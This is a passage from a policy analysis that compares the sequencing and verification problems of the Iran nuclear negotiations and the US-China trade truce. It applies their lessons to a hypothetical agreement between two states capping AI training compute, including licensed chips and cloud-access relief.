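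The negotiators discussed substitutes for a binding guarantee that the United States would stay in the deal. Iran could keep its advanced centrifuges in sealed storage instead of destroying them, and an Iranian official told Reuters that Iran could return to 60% enrichment if Washington broke the deal. These "inherent guarantees" would have given the United States more reason to stay but could not have prevented it from leaving, and they would also have let Iran break the deal more quickly.

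A and B would face the same trade-off. Inspectors could seal B's 150,000 chips, and B could recover them if A left the agreement, which would give A a reason to stay. Destroying the chips would make A safer, but B would have no chips to recover if A left. A sensible compromise would be to seal most of the chips and let B reopen the stores only after the verification body confirmed that A had left.

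After 2016, banks stayed away from Iran even when sanctions no longer applied. Iran's negotiators therefore wanted time to confirm that sanctions relief worked, by selling oil and moving the proceeds, before Iran took steps that were hard to reverse. The United States could lift a sanction in a day, but it could not order a bank to do business with Iran. The 50-million-barrel test was a reasonable response, and it suggests that the parties could have settled this issue.

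**Uranium at undeclared sites.** IAEA inspectors had found uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared. Iran wanted the inquiry closed before Re-Implementation Day. The agency's board had set a precedent in December 2015, when it closed an earlier inquiry into suspected weapons work a month before sanctions relief began. Western governments replied that the inquiry came from Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had to meet with or without a deal. They also did not want to trade away the agency's independence. In March 2022 Iran and the agency agreed on a timetable to settle the questions by June, but Grossi then reported that Iran's explanations were not technically credible. The board censured Iran, which responded by taking down the cameras.

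**Disputes outside the agreement.** In early March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia demanded written assurances that the new sanctions on it would not affect its trade with Iran. The talks paused on 11 March, and Russia said a few days later that it had received the assurances. Iran also wanted the United States to remove the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, from the American list of terrorist organisations. Trump had added the Guards in 2019, after leaving the agreement, and Iran saw the listing as part of the pressure campaign that a return should undo. Biden refused because he considered it a separate matter. American officials said in August that Iran had dropped the demand.

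The participants gave different reasons for the failure. American officials said Iran kept adding demands unrelated to the 2015 agreement. The Europeans said their August text went as far as they could, and that Iran then reopened the issue of the inspectors' inquiry. Raisi said an agreement would be meaningless unless the inquiry ended, and that a country was entitled to guarantees if its partner had already broken its word.

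The Western account fits the final weeks better, because Iran reopened a text that the other parties were close to accepting. Iran's account better explains why it valued the text so little. In *Foregone Conclusion?*, a history of the Iranian programme, Hoeller (2025) finds that distrust and a sense of "strategic loneliness" pushed Iran to resume and diversify its nuclear work. By 2022 Iran was also selling oil to China despite the sanctions. It had learned to manage without sanctions relief, so two uncertain years of relief were worth less to it.

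### The memorandum of June 2026

The next serious text came out of a war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil had passed. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan and Qatar mediated a ceasefire and a 14-paragraph memorandum of understanding, which American officials released on 17 June.

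The agreement between the US and Iran put shipping and oil first and left the nuclear questions for later. CNN published the full text in *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem).

| When | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Stops military operations, begins to lift the blockade, waives oil sanctions | Stops military operations, starts to let commercial ships through |
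| Within 30 days | Ends the blockade | Clears mines and other obstacles from the strait |
| During the talks | Imposes no new sanctions, sends no extra forces, makes frozen funds available | Keeps its nuclear programme as it is |
| In a final deal, due within 60 days | Ends all sanctions on an agreed schedule, helps arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction | Dilutes its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, or does more |

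Under paragraph 13, talks on the final deal would start only when both sides had begun to carry out the paragraphs on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds. A senior American official compared the arrangement to a dial, with more relief as Iran's behaviour improved. But the text did not specify how much relief Iran would gain or lose for particular conduct.

Under the clause on the blockade, the United States would let ships reach Iran in proportion to the traffic that Iran restored through the strait. This clause was better because anyone with satellite images or ship-tracking data could count the ships, and neither side had to do much before the other did its part.

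The nuclear freeze was much weaker. It was a promise to maintain the status quo, but inspectors had not seen the uranium enriched to 60% for a year and nobody else could check it, so only Iran knew what the status quo was. The memorandum also provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance, but did not name its members or give it a way to settle disputes.

Even the start of the 60 days was unclear, because reports disagree on when the deal was signed. Treene and colleagues were told that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had signed digitally on 14 June. AP reported in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) that Trump signed on 17 June, and CBS News dated the signing to 18 June in *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*. The 60 days would therefore have ended between 13 and 17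 August. A difference of a few days mattered little here, but A and B would have less time to spare.

### Had Iran agreed to admit inspectors?

On 21 June, the US Treasury issued General License X, which allowed purchases of Iranian oil until 21 August. The next day, after the first round of talks in Switzerland, Vance announced that Iran had agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back. He called this "a major milestone" and expected conversations with the agency to begin that week, according to AFP's *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country* (2026). Tehran said the same day that it had made "no new commitments", according to Semafor's *US eases oil sanctions on Iran* (2026).

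On 24 June Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there were no plans to give inspectors access. Iran indicated that its key sites would stay closed until a final deal was in place and sanctions had ended. On 26 June Grossi contradicted Gharibabadi, saying "There is an agreement" and that complying with it required giving the agency access (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). Grossi wanted the first visit to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

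Iran had the better argument about timing. The only IAEA inspection work the memorandum mentions is supervising the dilution of uranium, and the schedule for that was left to the final deal. Grossi was right that Iran could not complete the deal without admitting inspectors, but the published text did not require Iran to admit them in June. American officials told CNN that Iran had made further commitments through private channels. If it did, those commitments could not serve as a checkpoint, because Iran could deny them and no third party could tell who was right. Much the same had happened in 2008, when the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism based on a mostly oral agreement about verification.

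The word "invite" caused part of the trouble, because a government can invite inspectors and then spend months discussing visas, routes and safety. For A and B, the step should be a physical event with a date. "By day 4, inspectors have sealed every entrance to the hidden site" leaves much less room for dispute than "B agrees to the return of inspectors".

### Sixteen days of oil relief

On 7 July the Revolutionary Guards attacked three tankers in the strait. The Saudi embassy in Washington said that Saudi and Qatari ships were among the targets. The Treasury revoked the oil licence the same day, 16 days after issuing it. A narrower licence, X1, replaced it and allowed only the winding down of existing business. National Law Review's *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict* (2026) gives the legal details.

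CBS News reported that buyers had until 17 July to finish deals already in progress, and that the money had to go into a blocked, interest-bearing account. Iran therefore could not spend the proceeds. American forces also struck targets inside Iran.

Each side accused the other of breaking the memorandum. The US military called the tanker attacks a clear violation of the ceasefire. Gharibabadi said revoking the licence was a breach. An American official replied that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" and remained in effect, and that negotiators were still working towards a final deal.

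The text supports parts of both positions. Attacking tankers clearly broke Iran's promise to use its best efforts for safe passage. But the United States had promised oil waivers from the signing until sanctions ended, and no paragraph allowed it to withdraw them early. A short clause could have covered this, for example by suspending the licence while attacks continued and restoring it after 14 days without one. Without such a clause, the American response looked like punishment at Washington's discretion. Withdrawing the waivers was at least easy to reverse and closely related to the breach, unlike the air strikes, which also gave Iran a new grievance.

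Better monitoring would not have saved the arrangement, because everyone could see the attacks. Iran wanted to keep some control of the strait, while the United States and the Gulf states wanted navigation to return to what it had been before the war. The memorandum had put off the question of control by guaranteeing free passage for only 60 days and leaving the later rules to talks between Iran and Oman. The order of the steps affected only when the conflict between their interests would surface.

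Washington lost relatively little by granting relief early, because it could end the oil licence overnight and limit the loss to sales already made. Daniel Tannebaum, a former Treasury official, told CBS News that China and India were the licence's main beneficiaries. The United States did not obtain any check on the uranium, because it had exchanged the licence for open shipping without including inspections.

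### The staged drafts of late 2026

Mediation continued after the breakdown. In early August Qatar said another draft was circulating (Hilotin, *US-Iran deal takes shape as Qatar says draft agreement is 'circulating'*). In September Iran proposed seven steps over seven days to reopen the strait and end the blockade. Trump rejected the plan, but Iran's foreign ministry said it was still the basis of the talks in November (Reuters, *Draft US-Iran deal takes shape, with Hormuz reopening on the table*).

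No official text of the autumn drafts is public, and what follows comes mostly from unnamed officials. On 25 October Qatari mediators presented a draft in Tehran whose schedule also ran for seven days. Mills and Adballah (2026), in *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war*, reported that each side would take a confidence-building step every day and that several countries would act as guarantors. A senior Iranian official dismissed this account in *Iran sees only unacceptable ideas in latest mediation to end war* (Mills and Hafezi, 2026), saying that Qatar had brought only unacceptable ideas that did not amount to an offer.

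A fuller description came from the broadcaster Al Arabiya, as relayed by the Indian outlet NDTV Profit. It included these terms:

- Each concession would depend on an independently verified step by the other side.
- Iran would send its highly enriched uranium to an agreed third country or dilute it.
- The strait would reopen within seven days of an initial understanding.
- Mediators and guarantors would handle delays and alleged violations before they led to renewed fighting.
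- China might act as guarantor and oversee the implementation.

If the report is accurate, the drafters had fixed two of the worst faults in the June terms. Each stage would have required confirmation rather than vaguely defined good behaviour, and a dispute over a tanker would have gone to the guarantors before anyone revoked a licence. But daily steps would have been a problem because inspectors cannot confirm in a day that a bombed tunnel still holds all its uranium. The early steps would have had to be simple ones, such as the passage of a certain number of ships.

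China would be a mixed choice as guarantor. It is Iran's main oil customer, so it has influence over Iran and wants the strait open. But it has less influence over the United States, so Iran would still have lacked protection against an American attack. A and B would do better with a guarantor that can put pressure on both of them, such as a country that supplies both with essential parts for chip factories.

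On 3 November, Sputnik's *US Approves Draft Agreement With Iran Presented by Qatari Mediators* (2026) repeated a claim by the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed that the United States had accepted the draft. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, the newspaper cited unnamed sources in the delegations, and the United States did not announce it afterwards.

### From seven days to two

Another version of the plan became public after the American midterm elections of 3 November. Sky News Arabia's *خطة اليومين.. أكسيوس يكشف بنود اتفاق محتمل مع إيران* summarised an account by the American news site Axios:

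1. On the first day, the United States lifts the blockade and releases part of Iran's frozen money. Iran formally invites inspectors to the bombed sites, under the arrangement it had made with the agency in Cairo in 2025.
2. On the second day, the strait reopens.
3. Nuclear talks then begin, with the highly enriched uranium as the main subject.

Boston 25 News' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* reports nearly the same plan, citing regional officials, except that Iran would allow inspectors at the bombed sites. In the Axios version, it would only send an invitation. The same difference had caused the quarrel in June. The reopening of the strait would also follow an arrangement between Iran and Oman that Washington had not approved.

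Neither government wanted the same order of steps as the mediators. The United States wanted to discuss the nuclear questions, including access for inspectors, from the start. Iran wanted seven conditions met before nuclear talks. According to Boston 25 News, Iran's core demands were an end to the blockade, sanctions relief, the release of frozen assets, compensation for war damage and an end to hostilities across the region.

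Iran shortened its timetable without changing those conditions. In an interview published on 20 November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the United States should meet its commitments on the first day and Iran would open the strait on the second. He said the exchange could take one day, or even two hours, if the United States accepted Iran's terms, according to *Пробив* in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart.

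A shorter gap between steps reduces the risk of going first. If the United States lifted the blockade at noon and the strait was still closed at two o'clock, its ships could resume the blockade that afternoon. Even this offer produced no deal, so the main American objection was probably not the risk of moving first on the strait. The larger risk would have come later, in the nuclear talks. When they began, Iran would already be free of the blockade and have some of its money back, while the United States would have an open strait but no firm commitment on the uranium. Iran could also close the strait again if the talks went badly.

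### The position in early December

By 29 November Araghchi had no progress to report. He said that Iran's proposal still stood and that Trump had already signed many of its demands, apparently referring to the June memorandum. Ghalibaf had told parliament the previous week that there would be no action and no talks until the United States met all seven conditions, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Trump said a deal would be good but he did not think the Iranians would make one (Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*).

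The latest report, *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*, from the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong on 4 December, describes the mediation as almost at a standstill, with attacks on ships continuing. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was still willing to talk, although its enemies had attacked it three times during earlier negotiations. Iran wanted a guarantee against another attack. Pakistan's prime minister called for a new round in Islamabad. Speaking in California on the same day, Trump repeated that he aimed to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

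### Failures of order and failures of interest

The two attempts offered different things first and depended on different kinds of evidence.

| | Vienna drafts, 2022 | June 2026 memorandum | Two-day plan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American step | Release of about $7 billion | Ceasefire, oil waivers, start of lifting the blockade | End of the blockade, some frozen funds |
| First Iranian step | No enrichment above 5%, release of prisoners | Ceasefire, safe passage for ships | An invitation to inspectors, or access |
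| Nuclear limits | Set out in the text | Left to 60 days of talks | Left to later talks |
| Could others check the first steps? | Yes | Shipping yes, nuclear freeze no | Blockade and strait yes, access disputed |
| Result | Never adopted | Oil licence revoked after 16 days | Not accepted by early December |

The Vienna talks had the better sequence because it began with a nuclear step that monitors could confirm, and both sides knew the final limits from having lived under them before. The talks failed because Iran doubted that sanctions relief would outlast Biden's presidency, and because neither side would give way on the inspectors' inquiry. A different order of steps would not have removed Iran's doubt about relief, which depended on who might win the 2024 election.

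The June memorandum failed because of both its sequencing and conflicts of interest. Setting no date for inspections was a sequencing mistake. The drafters could easily have added a date if Iran had agreed, but Iran may have signed only because there wasn't one. The quarrel over the strait was a conflict of interest, as is the disagreement about enrichment. In Vienna the United States was prepared to accept enrichment to 3.67%, but Trump now wants to end Iran's ability to enrich at all. No timetable can resolve that disagreement, because the Iranian government is determined to keep that ability.

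Iran's demand for guarantees grew between the two attempts. In 2022 it feared that a new US president would restore sanctions, and by 2026 it also had to consider that the president it was negotiating with might bomb it during the talks. Fear of an attack makes the early steps harder as well as the late ones, because it gives a government a reason to keep its uranium hidden and inspectors away.

Before they spend months on a timetable, A and B could find out whether the obstacle is the order of the steps or the package itself. The verification body could ask each government, in confidence, whether it would accept the whole package if every step took effect at the same time. If both say yes, tranches or a deposit can help with the order. If either says no, the negotiators need to change the package, perhaps by lowering the cap or letting B keep more chips under seal.

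## Choosing relief that can be delivered and taken back

Relief may never reach the country that earned it, because the firms that would have to provide it stay away. Iran had this problem after January 2016. Relief may also be impossible to withdraw if the country breaks the agreement again, a problem A would face as soon as it shipped B a chip.

### What reached Iran after January 2016

Iran's oil exports recovered within a year, but foreign investment did not.

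| | 2015 | After relief | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | Just over 1 million | Over 2 million by late 2016 | Roughly the level before the 2012 oil sanctions |
| Goods trade with the European Union | About €8 billion | About €21 billion in 2017 | About €28 billion in 2011 |
| Foreign direct investment | About $2 billion | About $5 billion in 2017 | $30–50 billion a year, which President Rouhani said Iran needed |
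| Large jets for Iran Air | None | 3 by May 2018 | 180 ordered from Airbus and Boeing |

Selling oil takes only a few large buyers, who pay within weeks. Building a factory or buying an airline fleet takes long-term loans, which the big European banks would not make. The United States had lifted the sanctions that punished foreigners for dealing with Iran, but it still barred its own banks from almost all Iranian business, and most dollar payments pass through American banks. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Iran also remained on an international blacklist for money laundering, and foreign investors could not easily tell which Iranian firms belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. In April 2016 the head of Iran's central bank said his country had gained "almost nothing" from the deal.

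The US government tried to help. When it settled an old Iranian claim over undelivered arms in January 2016, it flew in the first $400 million as foreign banknotes. In May, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was safe. HSBC's chief legal officer, a former US Treasury official, replied publicly that his bank did not intend to do such business. In October, the Treasury confirmed that foreign banks could handle dollar payments for Iran if the money did not pass through the American financial system. Some smaller banks were willing to do business with Iran, but the large ones were not.

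After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to obey the renewed sanctions. Most obeyed anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without moving money across borders. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

The United States had arguably kept its promise to lift the listed sanctions, but Iran had expected trade and investment to follow. The banks' caution turned out to be justified, since anyone who made a ten-year loan in 2016 would have faced new sanctions after two years.

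A's chip makers might hesitate in the same way. They have other customers waiting, and a new ban could leave them with unpaid orders. A could reduce the problem by buying the chips itself and delivering them to B. It could also guarantee by law that it will never punish a company for a sale made while the relief was in force.

### What A could offer B

The ratings here are judgements.

| Relief | Can A make sure it arrives? | Can A take it back? | Main weakness |
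|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Mostly, if A buys the chips itself | No, only future shipments | A delivered chip works for years |
| Cloud access | Yes, if providers are willing | Within hours | B keeps whatever it has trained |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Not yet | When the current licence runs out | B may refuse them or break the lock |
| Money held by a third party | Yes, if banks will move it | Only until B receives it | The holder may give in to pressure |
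| A's own restored cap | Yes, if B's inspectors can check | Immediately | Withdrawal restarts the race |

**Chip sales** are probably the relief B wants most, and they are the hardest for A to control afterwards. If A sends 50,000 H100-equivalents and B moves them all to a secret building, they could pass the cap in 58 days. If A sends no more than 7,900 at a time, and ships each batch only after inspectors have seen the last one installed, a diverted batch would need a year to pass the cap. This assumes that B has no other hidden chips.

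A can also limit total shipments to B. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of the H200, a faster relative of the H100, case by case, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that barred users cannot log in remotely. Such a ratio would limit B's new supply in proportion to A's, but it would not affect chips already delivered.

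**Cloud access** is easier to withdraw because the chips stay in A's data centres. If B's engineers rented 100,000 H100-equivalents for a forbidden run, the run would take 29 days, and A could stop it at any point. B's engineers could still download the half-trained model and finish training it at home. A's providers must also know who their customers are, because B could rent through front companies. B will worry that the providers are reading its data.

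**Money held by a third party** suits a final payment, because A cannot get the money back once B has it. The choice of holder matters. The $6 billion of Iranian money from the prisoner exchange of September 2023 was still in Qatar when Hamas attacked Israel the next month. Iran had already delivered its side of the exchange, but American officials then told members of Congress that they and Qatar had agreed to block the money for the time being. Like a guarantor, the holder should be one that neither side alone can pressure. A written rule should require the holder to release the money on the verification body's report and forbid release for any other reason.

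**A's own restored cap** is the relief that B needs for its security, and A can deliver it without any bank or company taking a risk. But if B is late with some factory records and A responds by training above the cap, A does what the agreement exists to prevent. A should therefore suspend the cap again only for another material breach, not as a penalty in minor disputes.

For lesser failures, A should withdraw cloud access first. Apart from the cap, cloud access is the only item in the table that A can already both provide and remove quickly. Withdrawing it would not stop B's declared chips from running, so inspectors would still need to watch them.

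### Chips that need a licence to keep running

A chip could be built to stop, or slow down, unless its owner regularly loads a new permission. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a built-in key for checking digital signatures.
2. The licensing body signs a short message that names the chip and states how long, or for how much computation, it may run.
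3. The owner loads the message. The chip confirms the signature and refuses a message that it has used before.
4. The chip counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, it slows to a small fraction of its speed until the next licence arrives.

The chip never needs an internet connection, so B could keep it in a closed network. The licensing body would not see what B computes.

The length of the licence determines how fast A can take the relief back. If 50,000 chips each receive a 90-day allowance and A stops renewing them the next day, B can still do about 1.6e26 FLOP of work, which is more than one forbidden run. With 30-day allowances, B can complete only about half a run. The chip must also cancel any unused allowance when a new one arrives, or B could save up several months' worth.

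Parts of this already exist. Advanced AI chips check that their internal software carries the manufacturer's signature before they start, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But those locks only have to stop ordinary customers, while B would be a state with laboratories, years to work on them and the chip in its hands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged that a state could probably get around today's chip security features. A lock that B can break without A noticing is worse than none, because A would believe it still had control.

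B would also fear a shutdown over an unrelated dispute, and real buyers have similar worries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such functions and argued that a built-in "kill switch" would also help hackers. Someone could steal the signing key and license every chip, or destroy it and stop them all.

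Some of these objections have answers. The verification body, rather than A, could hold the key and renew automatically unless its technical staff reported a breach. Only the chips that A delivers as relief would carry the lock, so B's economy would still run on its other chips. B might accept that if the alternative were no new chips at all. A should consider delivering such chips only in a later tranche, after both sides' engineers have tried to defeat the lock.

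### Geneva in May 2025 and the charges of breach

The closest precedent for two governments trading relief over chips is the American-Chinese truce that began in 2025. That April, both countries had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. On 4 April China had also started requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, phones and weapons.

On 12 May 2025, after talks in Geneva, the United States and China suspended most of their tariffs on each other for 90 days. The American rate fell from 145% to 30% and the Chinese rate from 125% to 10%. In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also agreed to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The text does not mention rare earths. It names the officials who would continue the talks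 but does not assign anyone to check compliance.

China then suspended its measures against listed American companies for 90 days (White & Case, 2025). Businesses could not tell whether the promise also covered the rare-earth licences. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said it did, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. The dates support Greer, since China had introduced the licences two days after the cut-off, in reply to American tariffs. But the licences applied to exports to every country, so China could say that they were not a measure against the United States.

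China kept requiring licences and approved them slowly. Only about a quarter of the applications made since April had succeeded by June, according to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week. CSIS thinks China used the delay as leverage without formally leaving the deal.

The United States replied with export curbs on chip design software. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold more than 70% of that market in China. Siemens received its letter about the curbs on 23 May, according to Ma and Zhong (2025), in *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*, and Synopsys received one on 29 May, according to Synopsys (2025). Trump did not publicly accuse China until 30 May, a week after the first penalty, when he wrote that it "HAS TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US". Greer accused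 China the same day of "slow rolling their compliance", as reported by Ma (2025), in *U.S. trade rep says China still restricts rare earths*.

China's commerce ministry answered on 2 June that it had kept its word and that the United States had not. It listed three American measures: new guidance on AI chip exports, the software curbs and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas (Beijing Review's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025)). The ministry also threatened unspecified retaliation, Bodeen reported in *China slams U.S. for ‘exacerbating the uncertainty’ by limiting chip design software* (2025).

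The United States had the better reading of the text. China had promised to lift its countermeasures, while the United States had made promises only about tariffs, so new chip controls did not break them. But nobody had written down what quantity of rare earths China should release, so neither side could prove its case. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, complained on 8 June that exports had risen, though "not as high as we believe we agreed to in Geneva" (Fortune (2025)).

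### London and the end of the software curbs

Officials met again in London and announced a framework on 11 June, under which China would supply rare earths and magnets and the United States would again admit Chinese students. The talks were supposed to settle the matter of the software curbs, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), but the curbs stayed in place for another three weeks.

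On 27 June China's commerce ministry said it would review export applications in exchange for the United States cancelling "corresponding" restrictions. Washington withdrew the software curbs on 2 July, 34 days after Synopsys had received its letter. Synopsys expected to restore its customers' access within three business days, according to *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), a Reuters report carried by the Oman Observer. A could imitate this penalty because the curbs were imposed and removed by letter, and customers could confirm the result themselves.

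A source close to the American discussions told Reuters that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate", meaning that it restricted many more goods so that it could trade away the restrictions. The tactic worked this time, but it also taught both governments to build up new restrictions before the next negotiation.

### The autumn escalation and the truce after Busan

In late July the two sides met in Stockholm and extended the tariff truce by another 90 days from 12 August, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). On 29 September the United States announced its "affiliates rule". Foreign companies on the US Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, and the rule extended this requirement to any firm at least half owned by a listed company. About 1,100 of the 3,400 listed parties were Chinese, according to The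 Sun (Malaysia)'s *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

Washington said the rule was closing a loophole. People's Daily Online's *China urges U.S. to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls and promised "necessary measures" in response. On 9 October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

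The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and suspended these measures for a year. China's commerce ministry said it would drop its penalties on American shipping once the United States had begun its own suspension. Neither side repealed much. The table shows three of the suspended measures.

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
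| China's controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The American dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) and from Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm notes that the bureau could bring the rule back without further notice. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports the Chinese side of the extension. According to Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10* (2026), China's ministry said the extra two months would let both governments assess how the arrangement had worked and seek a longer one.

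China's original licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force throughout. In May 2026 Greer gave China "a passing grade" on rare earths but said that some licences were still slow and that American officials had to intervene for individual companies (Mining Weekly, *China still drags its feet on rare earths sometimes, says Greer*, 2026).

### The American rule of 16 November 2026

A week after both governments extended the truce, the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*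 (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. The rule also applies after delivery, so an owner who later starts renting to Chinese firms needs permission then.

This limit would be strict for A and B, because 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach the cap. To rent as much compute as its 150,000 hidden chips provided, B would need 200 front companies that each stayed just under the limit and avoided being linked.

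Each government again said it was defending existing arrangements. Washington argued that it was making its rules on remote access match its limits on chip sales. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but the ministry did not say there which promise Washington had broken.

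China did not carry out the threat that month. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium and other minerals (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The next day the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond.

The rule also shows how a government can make its own relief harder to deliver. Before November, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the bureau now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023. Data-centre owners who thought the business was lawful learned of this view three years later. If A treated its cloud providers this way, few would return when A next invited them to serve B.

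Within days of the rule, bankers were reconsidering a loan for a Singapore firm that planned to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was already training its next flagship model on chips from Huawei, a domestic supplier. If that succeeds, access to American chips will be worth less to China as relief. Customers who switch suppliers often don't switch back. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse their* (2026) cites research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, in which American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Having spent that long searching, many would keep the new supplier even if the old one became available again.

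### What the truce can teach A and B

The truce has lasted for over a year with almost no formal verification, because the buyers can check deliveries themselves. Ford knows when its magnets have not arrived, and a Chinese chip designer knows whether its software works. Each government can also restore a suspended measure by publishing a notice, and each would suffer if the other restored its own. This is good evidence that A and B can exchange cloud access, software and chip deliveries without an inspector for every step, but weaker evidence that the exchange would survive a serious breach, since both presidents also wanted their planned meetings to go ahead.

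A and B could avoid some of the quarrels by also putting in writing a quantity and a date for each delivery, which Geneva lacked. They could also write in a ban on new restrictions on chips, software and cloud services while relief is running, unless the verification body has confirmed a breach. The affiliates rule and the November rule both caused disputes because no published promise clearly allowed or forbade them. A may dislike such a ban because A would have to leave a newly discovered loophole open until the two sides had discussed it. A short notice period of perhaps 30 days would be a reasonable compromise.

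The comparison does not hold for the cap itself, because these were trade controls and neither government promised to train smaller models or to stop building data centres. A late shipment of magnets can still arrive next month, but B cannot return what it gained from a forbidden run. If B trained a model in secret, no company in A would run short of anything, so none would raise the alarm as Ford did. Greer could accept "a passing grade" on rare earths, but a single run over the cap could undo the agreement even if B's other nine runs complied.

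Trade disputes could also disrupt the return to limits. The American tariff plan of 25 November did not concern chips, yet it gave China a new reason to reconsider its mineral exports. A and B should agree that neither may withhold chips, cloud access or inspections because of an unrelated dispute. Otherwise a dispute over steel, for example, could interrupt the recount of B's chips.

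## Guarding against a second breach and rebuilding confidence

Once both states are back within the limits, either could break them again. They can lower that risk by ensuring that neither would gain from a second breach, and they can try to change what each believes about the other's intentions. Changing beliefs is slower and less certain, but removing the incentive can work without it.

### Deterrence without trust

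Suppose a second secret run would be worth 6 points to B, and getting caught would cost it 20 in lost trade, cloud access and chips. B keeps the model even if inspectors catch it, so B breaks even when the chance of detection is 30%:

6 − 20 × 0.30 = 0

If inspectors catch 90% of violations, B loses 12 points on average by cheating. This calculation does not depend on whether A thinks B is honest. Hostile governments regularly make agreements on this basis. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

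Trust still makes an agreement easier to run, because a suspicious A will demand more inspections and treat more alarms as breaches. But strong enforcement can hinder trust. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a study in which people who cooperated under binding contracts attributed each other's cooperation to the contract rather than to trustworthiness. Robbins (2016) argues that constraints raise trust when people think the other party behaves well because of the constraints. That kind of trust would presumably disappear if the constraints were removed.

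Evidence from relations between governments is more encouraging. Hoffman argues in *Building Trust* that governments come to trust each other after making agreements that protect them from their worst fears, which are domination by outsiders and defeat by rivals at home. Such agreements give each government a voice in joint decisions and offer concessions to its domestic opponents. A and B could therefore set up the penalties and inspections first, and leave B room to do more than the agreement requires, because A can learn much about B's intentions only from what B does voluntarily.

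### Why a government can rarely bind its successor

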